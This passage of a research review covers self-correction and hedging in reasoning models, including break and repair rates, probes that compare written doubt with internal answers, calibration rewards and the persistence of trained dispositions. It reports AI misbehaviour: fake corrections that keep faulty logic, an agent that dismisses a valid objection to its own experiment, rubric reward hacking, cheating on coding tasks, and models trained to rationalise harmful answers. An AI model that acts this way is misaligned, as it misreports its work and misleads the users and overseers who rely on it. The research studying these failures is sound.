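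CoFiRE did not make the model better at repairing errors. On Video-MME questions where the model searched for more frames, it corrected 26.3 percent of its wrong first answers, compared with 26.6 percent under the standard method. With CoFiRE, it corrected 56 wrong answers but changed 47 right ones to wrong, about 22 percent of the answers it had first gotten right. In one of those 47 cases, the model had correctly given the length of a journey as 3,224 miles. It then found a graphic reading "254,000 miles", which described the American rail network in 1916, and switched to the option with that number. A heavier penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones made the model search less often and lowered its overall accuracy.

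### Second solutions and fake corrections

Models that reason at length often solve a problem and then try another solution without being asked. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared first and later solutions from five open models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Among cases where at least one solution was wrong, the later solution changed a right answer to a wrong one 13.0 to 21.2 percent of the time, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.9 to 7.1 percent of the time.

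The first range excludes the right answers that stayed right, so it is not a break rate. But the figures imply a repair rate of only about 1 to 8 percent. Difficult questions might explain why repairs were rare, but not why breaks outnumbered repairs for every model on both tests. Fresh attempts of equal quality would repair and break about the same number of answers, so the later solutions must have been worse than the first.

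Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error early in its reasoning, then sorted its responses into three groups. In a true correction, the model finds and fixes the error. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it changes the wording but keeps the faulty logic.

| Where the model responded | True | Fake | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
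| First solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| Later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

Fake correction is an especially misleading form of performative hedging because it looks like a repair to the reader. The prompts in the experiment pointed to real errors, so the results don't show how often the model would abandon a correct step if a prompt wrongly flagged it.

The researchers' remedy, RED, works without training the model. It steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution and stops it once its answer has settled. On AIME 2025, RED halved the length of Qwen3-8B's replies and raised its accuracy from 61.1 to 63.3 percent. That gain is two more correct answers out of 90, from three attempts at each of 30 problems.

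### Guidance at every token

A score for the final answer doesn't tell a model where its reasoning went wrong. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, give it feedback at every token of its own attempts:

1. The model, as student, sees only the problem and writes a solution.
2. A copy of the model, as teacher, also sees a verified solution. It reads the student's text and assigns probabilities to each next token.
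3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the loss at each position is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible tokens. For example, after finishing a wrong solution, the student might have a 0.9 probability of stopping and a 0.1 probability of writing "Wait", while the teacher's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

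An earlier version of this method used a fixed teacher, which guided the student poorly. Even when given the verified solution, the teacher assigned an average probability of 94.5 percent to stopping at the end of a wrong solution. Yin and colleagues instead replace the teacher with the updated model after every training step, so anything the student learns about revising also improves the teacher. They also train the student on shorter rewrites of its correct solutions.

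The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four sets of competition problems. The model answered with its thinking mode off in every row except the last.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5% | 3,922 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 20.3% | 3,705 |
| Fixed teacher | 30.4% | 6,009 |
| Updated teacher and shorter rewrites | 66.0% | 17,561 |
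| Untrained, thinking mode on | 62.1% | 18,120 |

The improvement from 19.5 to 66.0 percent looks less dramatic next to the last row, which shows that Qwen3-8B could already do nearly as well by reasoning at length. The training may mainly have brought this ability into non-thinking mode. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 26.9 percent after training, well short of the 36.9 percent it scored untrained in thinking mode. Gemma-4-12B-IT gives better evidence of a new gain, because its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 63.6 percent while its replies stayed the same length.

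Training also reduced the probability that Qwen3-8B would stop after a wrong solution from 92.6 to 26.3 percent. Yin and colleagues measured this only on wrong solutions, so a model that said "Wait" after every solution, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. The higher accuracy suggests that the extra doubt did not ruin many right answers, but the improvement could have come from corrected mistakes, better first attempts, or both.

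### Learning from accounts of past attempts

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a coding agent on its own accounts of its attempts to fix software faults. The agent writes each account after seeing feedback on the attempt. The researchers prompt it to identify an important assumption or decision, the evidence for and against it, any correction, and signs of when the lesson applies. Training then raises the probability of the words in the account, but not of the actions. The agent doesn't see its old accounts in later attempts.

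The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. The model solved 44.2 percent before training, 49.2 percent after 20 updates with the new method, and 48.0 percent after 40 updates of reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods is only six faults. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model solved 23.9 percent before training and 25.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract reports 26.8 percent for the new method, but its results section reports 29.0 percent.

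A model can also learn from written accounts when every attempt fails. Reinforcement learning that compares replies with one another provides no training signal then, because all the scores are the same. Light and colleagues trained the agent on individual faults that it had failed to fix in 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it fixed one of them 1.75 percent of the time and another 3.29 percent.

The method also seems to favour good decisions. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, labelled steps in old attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates with the method, 32 percent of the correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21 percent of the incorrect ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 44 and 45 percent.

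However, each account is itself a first explanation, and no filter removes bad ones before training. Light and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce plausible but mistaken explanations. Training on accounts like those in Zhou's experiment, where a small model almost always blamed formatting first, could strengthen that habit. Withholding the final test result from the agent did not change the score on SWE-bench Verified. The agent may have learned enough from its own tests, or the benefit may not depend much on how accurate the accounts are.

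### More repairs without more breaks

Of these methods, only SCoRe has evidence that training raised the repair rate without raising the break rate. The best evidence comes from programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained a model on one set of problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. The table also includes the other results with at least one of the two rates available.

| Comparison | Repair rate | Break rate |
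|---|---|---|
| SCoRe on HumanEval, before → after | 17% → 32% | 9% → 6% |
| Paired answers on HumanEval, before → after | 17% → 10% | 9% → 11% |
| Video questions, standard method → CoFiRE | 27% → 26% | 22% with CoFiRE |
| Failed tool calls, before → after reinforcement learning | 27% → 41% | Not measured |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so SCoRe's higher repair rate means about 25 repaired programs instead of 13. The increase is probably real, but it comes from an old model tested on a task similar to the one it was trained on.

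The last row comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools. Two versions of a model, one with reinforcement learning and one without, continued from the same 191 records of failed calls. The trained version was more likely to fix the call, for instance by removing an argument that the tool didn't accept. Every record contained a failure, so the test didn't measure how often either version would spoil a correct call.

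## Words of doubt that do not reflect the model's belief

Reinforcement learning can make a model write "wait" more often without making it more accurate, and some models respond to a real error with a fake correction that keeps the faulty logic. Training could cause this in at least two ways. Graders might give higher scores to answers that sound cautious. A model might also copy a careful teacher's phrases without learning when to use them, and there is much better evidence for this explanation.

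### Rewards for a cautious tone

Developers often train models on scores from a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Most of the evidence suggests that reward models favour plain statements over hedged ones, so training on their scores would tend to reduce hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements highest and hedged ones lowest. In the human preference data behind such models, people chose hedged text 9 percent less often than plain text.

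The bias persists in later reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added hedges to answers, and every reward model it tested preferred a wrong answer without a hedge. Hedging the right answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6 percent. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in language models acting as judges, but human judges did not show it in a small test.

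Ordinary graders are therefore likely to make models sound too sure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges favour vague statements more than people do, which is a partial exception. But a vague answer can sound completely confident, so this preference for vagueness isn't a preference for doubt.

A developer who wanted a skeptical model would probably change the grader, for instance by giving it a rubric, a written list of qualities to reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise, so training can raise the score by exploiting the biases alone. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that meet a rubric's wording but not its intent. If a rubric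 rewarded "considers that the first explanation may be wrong", a model might satisfy it by adding one sentence saying so. Training could plausibly produce performative hedging this way, but this is a conjecture, since neither paper is specifically about hedging.

### Copied hesitation

A model can learn to use words of doubt by imitating another model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model, trained on another model's reasoning, with models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On competition maths problems, the distilled model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while the others almost never did. The paper treats these words as a sign of more flexible reasoning, so the distilled model may have learned some of that skill as well as the wording.

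Fine-tuning can teach a model how often to use a phrase before it teaches the model why the phrase is used. Suppose a teacher model writes "Wait" after one paragraph in ten, always because it has found an error. A student model could match that frequency by writing "Wait" after a random tenth of its paragraphs, without detecting any errors. Further training would reward the student for putting the word in the right places, but the student would have to recognise errors to do that.

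*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports failures that fit this account. Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes repeated themselves or kept reflecting without ever giving an answer. The paper says they copied the larger model's patterns "without internalizing the reasoning logic". That is an interpretation of failed outputs, and the paper also notes that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4 on maths benchmarks. A more direct test would compare how often "wait" leads to a correction in DeepSeek-R1 and in the small models.

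### Comparing the text with the model's internal answer

To find out whether a model's written doubt is genuine, researchers can compare it with the model's activations. Probes had already found answers fixed before reasoning in small models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole reasoning text of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. At many points in each text, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

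- **Probe:** this read the model's activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- **Monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. It named the option the text was heading for, or replied that the text did not yet show one.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to predict R1's final answer. It was right 88 percent of the time on average, while a simpler probe that read one token at a time was right 32 percent of the time. A probe with the same multi-token design, trained on random answers, was right 28 percent of the time, about chance, so the successful probe was apparently reading R1's answer rather than computing its own.

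If the probe and the forced answer reveal the model's choice long before the monitor can, the model is writing as if it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measured it by comparing how fast each method's accuracy changed as the text went on. A value near zero means the text and the model's internal answer developed together.

| Model | Easy questions: probe / forced answer | Hard questions: probe / forced answer |
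|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 / 0.505 | 0.012 / 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 / 0.334 | 0.227 / 0.185 |

The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start. On the hard ones, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, accuracy from the text almost exactly matched accuracy from the activations on these hard questions, but GPT-OSS still showed a clear gap between the two.

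One easy question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's choice with more than 90 percent confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

A model that already favours an answer may still genuinely consider the others, just as a person who is 90 percent sure may sensibly check the alternatives. The check is genuine if it could change the answer. The monitor was also instructed not to guess too early, which probably explains part of its delay. But most of the later text on easy questions made little difference. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

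Which questions are easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models distilled from R1 on the easy questions. These models' answers took longer to become readable from the activations, and the gap between probe and monitor was smaller, particularly early in the reasoning. Performative reasoning may therefore become more common as models improve and more questions become easy for them.

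### Backtracking and real changes of belief

The same study contains the main evidence that some expressions of doubt are genuine. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step, roughly a paragraph, where a model corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then separated out the responses to easy questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout.

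| Model | Marked steps per 100, confident throughout | Marked steps per 100, other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Both models expressed doubt or changed course about twice as often in the less confident responses. If these phrases were unrelated to the model's belief, the rates should have been about equal. But the figures do not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Confident responses still contained them about half as often as the others, and the less confident group included every response that fell below 90 percent confidence at any point, whether or not its leading answer changed.

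A stricter test is whether a particular "wait" occurs near a change in the internal answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of 20 percent in the probe's leading answer from one step to the next, then checked the surrounding ten steps. On easy questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a change, and GPT-OSS reconsidered 59 percent of the time after a change and 35 percent otherwise. On hard questions, the link disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. Changing the window or threshold also altered the results substantially, so they conclude that there is no simple connection between when a model reconsiders and when its internal answer changes. Frequent backtracking is thus some evidence that a model was unsure during a response, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that its internal answer changed at that point.

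Some cases do look like real revision, in which R1 replaces a confident first explanation for a relevant reason. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1 identified a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

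### Text that continues after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared text and activations at every step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations in a model's intermediate layers into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared in it.

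The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9 percent of steps across seven benchmarks. Agreement ranged from 4 percent for one model on a planning task to 92 percent for another on general knowledge. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the internal measure had stabilised while the model was still writing out its reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether this extra text affected the answer. Replacing it with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Stopping the reasoning at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping it at a random step. These interventions are better evidence of empty reasoning than the timing alone, because they show that the models did not need much of the text.

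The study's measure tracks the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong one looks uncommitted. The measure therefore can't show how often models express doubt they don't have while defending a mistaken first explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss beliefs spread over several tokens and that their categories of mismatch overlap. In a separate test of whether the internal signal influences the answer, they report the strongest effect across several settings, which may overstate the signal's influence.

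They also found that the more written reasoning improved accuracy, the less text and activations tended to agree (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to conflict with R1's close match between text and belief on hard questions. The conflict may not be real, because the planning task accounts for much of the correlation and the rank correlation was not significant. But reasoning can clearly help a model reach an answer without showing when it did so.

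### How much confidence "I think" conveys

Phrases such as "I think" and "likely" in a final answer could still be informative if a model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the confidence that accompanies each phrase. They had a model answer the same question several more times, and took its confidence in a sentence to be the share of those answers that did not contradict it. A phrase's value in a given task is the average over the n sentences that contain it:

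value of phrase = [c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(sₙ)] / n,

where c(s) is the confidence in sentence s. Suppose "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Its value is then 0.7.

This measure doesn't require a model to use words as people do. A model might write "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, and a reader could learn to interpret that if the model did so consistently. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, and the table shows four of them. The errors are the average gap between a phrase's value and the model's confidence in individual sentences containing it. The spread is how much the values of different phrases varied within a task, relative to their average.

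| Model | Error on the same task | Error on a different task | Spread between phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 19% |

Across all 13 models, the spread ranged from 8 to 29 percent. If GPT-5's phrases had an average value of 0.80, a spread of 16 percent would mean they typically differed from that average by only about 0.13. The values also shifted between tasks, so a reader who had learned what "likely" meant in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would often misjudge its meaning in answers to another.

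Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan included sentences without a hedge as a separate category. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore infer something about such a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little more from which phrase it uses.

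This method measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same false claim every time counts as fully confident. The prompt also asked models to hedge when uncertain, and they may hedge differently without that request. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports a related weakness in how models process hedges. Expressions of doubt inserted into factual statements had little effect on small models, while larger models began to adjust their confidence accordingly.

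### An objection raised and dismissed

Doubt can also be specific and correct yet have no effect. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks. In one run, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro created artificial data about slips and tested how well several models classified them. None exceeded 85 percent accuracy, so the agent declared its hypothesis refuted.

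In its discussion, the agent asked whether the artificial data might be harder than real data, and wrote that this was plausible. It then dismissed the objection for three reasons:

- Frequency-based features had improved the results in a particular pattern. That pattern came from the way the agent had built the data.
- Accuracy was 100 percent on cases with no touch. Those cases were irrelevant to how hard the slips were to classify.
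- One kind of model had done better or worse than another. The comparison was not like for like, and it did not address the difficulty of the data.

The agent already had evidence that the objection was right. Accuracy had reached 100 percent on the same task with an earlier version of the data that had much larger slips. The agent could have withdrawn its conclusion or tested data at several levels of difficulty, but it left the conclusion unchanged.

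An agent that had only copied a cautious phrase would probably not have found such a relevant objection. The objection may have reflected real uncertainty, but nobody examined the model's activations to check. We know only that the doubt did not affect the conclusion, which is one part of performative hedging.

Such failures seem to be common. Fei and colleagues report that in 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and did not correct it. Another AI agent labeled the runs, and it agreed well with human experts overall on a sample of 50. However, Fei and colleagues do not report its accuracy on this label, and they consider the broader category that contains it less reliable. Limits on time and tokens may also have prevented some agents from repeating their experiments, though those agents could still have weakened their conclusions by adding a few words.

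### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence as a number and to score that number against the result. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is never negative. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

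Suppose an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.09 for stating 90 percent and 0.25 for a habitual "fifty-fifty". If the chance is really 50 percent, the expected penalty is 0.41 for stating 90 percent and 0.25 for stating 50 percent. The rule penalises both indiscriminate doubt and false certainty, which a grader that judges only tone cannot do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this rule in reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. The first part is necessary because the penalty alone would let a model earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With both parts, an answer with honest confidence earns an expected reward of

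p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so the model always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same reward by averaging over different levels of acceptable risk.

Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for being wrong on purpose than for answering honestly. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

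Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares results on these questions and six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
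|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward reduced the error to roughly half that of the untrained model. An error of 0.21 is still large, so the improvement only partly carried over.

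Written reflection improved calibration much less than the reward did. When the researchers prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. A developer can therefore make a model's stated confidence more accurate without making it write more about its doubts. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type penalty during fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

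### Why accurate doubt may not lead to revision

Damani and colleagues had the model give its answer before analysing its uncertainty and stating its confidence, so it could not change the answer after expressing doubt. Their results are evidence that training can make doubt sincere, in the sense that it matches the chance of error, but do not show whether the model corrects more of its wrong answers or changes fewer right answers to wrong ones.

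Even a model that could still change its answer might have no reason to. Suppose it considers three causes of a software fault and gives them accurate probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. It should name the first, even though that explanation is probably wrong. To find a better answer, it needs both a test that distinguishes the causes and the skill to interpret the result, and a scoring rule provides neither.

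The combined reward, which subtracts a Brier penalty from an ordinary reward for being right, favours checking before answering, but so does the ordinary reward alone. If a check raises the chance of a right answer from 20 to 40 percent, the ordinary reward rises by 0.20 on average. The combined reward rises by only 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16, if the model reports its confidence honestly. If a check raises the chance from 60 to 90 percent, the gains are 0.30 for the ordinary reward and 0.45 for the combined reward. Before any rescaling during training, the combined reward therefore gives a model less incentive than the ordinary reward to improve an explanation that is probably wrong, and more incentive to improve one that is probably right.

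Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence shows which answers need review, since the model could state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model trained with the Brier penalty did modestly better than that. On the trained task, it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 69 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 100 percent. It can therefore still be too confident in an explanation simply because it produced that one.

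A developer can act on the stated confidence even if the model doesn't. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence in it, which gave better results than a simple majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026), which extends this kind of training, also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, when it can still change its answer.

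## Whether a trained habit of doubt survives later training and new settings

Further training can overwrite a model's habit of doubt. This is the closest counterpart to human forgetting, because a model's weights do not change with time alone. Long conversations, competing instructions and unfamiliar tasks change the model's input but not its weights, so the model still has the habit but may not use it.

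### Same weights, different input

In a long task, a model keeps building on its first explanation. By the hundredth step, it may be reading mostly its own work, all of which assumes the explanation it ought to doubt. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a record of ten dead-end searches kept one model from trying a better line of search. Short tests can miss problems that develop over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured, though these failures were not poor diagnoses.

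An instruction such as "answer briefly and confidently" can make a model less likely to check its first explanation. Trained habits seem to withstand competing instructions better than prompted ones. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained 11 personas into three open models and found them more robust than personas created by prompting or steering activations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded traits that included humility under uncertainty and openness to correction. Harmful prompts influenced the resulting model less than a comparable one, but it still responded to prompts asking for beneficial behaviour.

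*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on unfamiliar tasks. It trained a large Qwen model on 363 long tasks, none in software engineering. The model became better at fixing software, and a comparison of its work before and after training showed that it also verified its results better. A habit of checking can apparently carry over to a different kind of work, although the study did not establish that better checking caused the higher scores.

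Stating the reason for a habit in the training examples may help the habit carry over to new settings. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions. When each training example began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 94.5 percent. An irrelevant opening sentence also raised the figure, to 62.5 percent, which the researchers could not explain, so the stated reason may account for only part of the gain.

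### How new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. It happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them to fit only the new examples. In *ACLArena* (2026), one training method raised an agent's score on multi-step searches from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered its score for following instructions from 84.8 to 53.6.

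In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under imitation and reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same improvement on the new task, the model lost much more of its earlier ability with imitation than with reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable replies, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to write. Suppose a model gives the right answer A 60 percent of the time, an equally right answer B 20 percent of the time, and a wrong answer C the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove C and leave A and B in their old proportions, at 75 and 25 percent. Imitating examples that always use B moves the model to B alone. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities π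 are from the old ones π₀:

D = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It comes to 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for imitation, although both models now answer perfectly.

In a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even, this distance explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting. Swapping π and π₀ in the formula raised that to 96 percent. In language models, the swapped version explained 71 percent. The distance seems to matter more than the training method, because when the small network imitated the set of correct labels closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

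*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current outputs. Imitating outputs that the model had written before training caused severe forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote new outputs in rounds during training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for a simple classifier, in which imitation also fits the style of the examples and can therefore disturb predictions that were already correct.

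These studies show which kinds of later training preserve more of what a model already does, so a habit of doubt should be more likely to survive reinforcement learning than imitation of someone else's text. They do not show whether doubt learned by reinforcement learning outlasts doubt learned by imitation. Testing that would require teaching the habit both ways and then giving both models the same further training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) hints that heavy imitation could make a habit harder to remove. After too much imitation training, models had overconfident token probabilities, and reinforcement learning then changed their weights less and improved their scores less. But the paper measured what the models went on to learn and did not test which habits they kept.

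### Honesty and character after harmless training

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to review its first explanations, trained it further on something else, and then measured its repair and break rates again. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2026 work on automated alignment research did not test whether improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The available evidence is about related dispositions, such as admitting ignorance or following a set of principles.

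Admitting ignorance is probably the behaviour closest to self-doubt. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions that require combining facts. Afterwards, the models more often made up answers to questions they could not answer. Their activations still differed between what they knew and what they did not, and 60 steps of honesty training restored much of their tendency to admit ignorance. Ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed the expression of doubt without destroying the information behind it. If the same is true of a model's habit of checking its first explanations, a developer who notices the loss could repair it with little training.

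de la Fuente and Conmy measured how quickly harmless training can remove a disposition that other researchers had deliberately installed. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model much less likely to choose murder or the theft of data in fictional scenarios. One version had learned only from example replies. The other had first gone through midtraining, an earlier stage in which a model reads many documents, in this case about the philosophy.

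Both versions were then trained on generic instructions with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. At its worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88 percent of the improvement, compared with 39 percent for the other version. Meanwhile, scores on hard science questions recovered, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the model was getting better. Each figure comes from a single training run.

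This result complicates the advice to train on a model's own outputs. Training on them preserves whatever behaviour they contain, and generic answers without the new disposition probably pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Timing also mattered, because the model kept both its new disposition and most of its ability in science when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the generic answers into the original training instead of adding them afterwards.

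Other dispositions have lasted better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shaped a model's behaviour during pretraining, and the effect survived later fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reviews two earlier cases. It reports that the effects of training on principles in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during reinforcement learning on other abilities. Starting early may help, but these studies used different models and tests, so they cannot establish that.

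Developers may also replace a model with a new one trained on its outputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait through ten generations of models in this way. The teacher always expressed the trait, the first students expressed it 53 to 58 percent of the time, and the tenth generation 18 to 25 percent of the time. The trait's strength in the activations, as measured by a probe, fell less, to 56 to 58 percent of the teacher's value. As with admitting ignorance, a disposition can weaken in a model's behaviour while much of it remains in the activations.

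### When later training rewards the opposite

Later training can also reward the behaviour that the habit was meant to prevent. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model read documents about a fictional trading charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions about which ship to send. In every example, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13 percent.

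In conversation, the altered model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose profit. Similarly, a model could stop checking its first guesses but keep explaining why they need checking. However, the original model had learned its motive from documents, and a habit practised on many tasks might be harder to override.

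Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, more thorough training in five rules, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded the trained models and the original for breaking the rule against helping people cause harm, but only when a harmful request was written as a maths problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. The models trained on the rules reached 60 percent by then and about the same level as the original after 120 steps. Continuing to reward models for following the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65 percent.

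The trained models remembered their rules, but in 92 percent of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34 percent of its harmful answers. Reminding the trained models of the rules in the prompt did not restore their refusals. If developers rewarded quick answers, a model trained to doubt might similarly learn to reason that its first explanation was too obvious to need checking.

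Some of the training survived in behaviour that the later rewards did not target. In separate experiments, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The models trained on the rules learned to cheat on these tasks, but on simple writing tasks with an obvious loophole in the scoring they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference to these results, although stating a reason had helped the boxed answers carry over to new questions.

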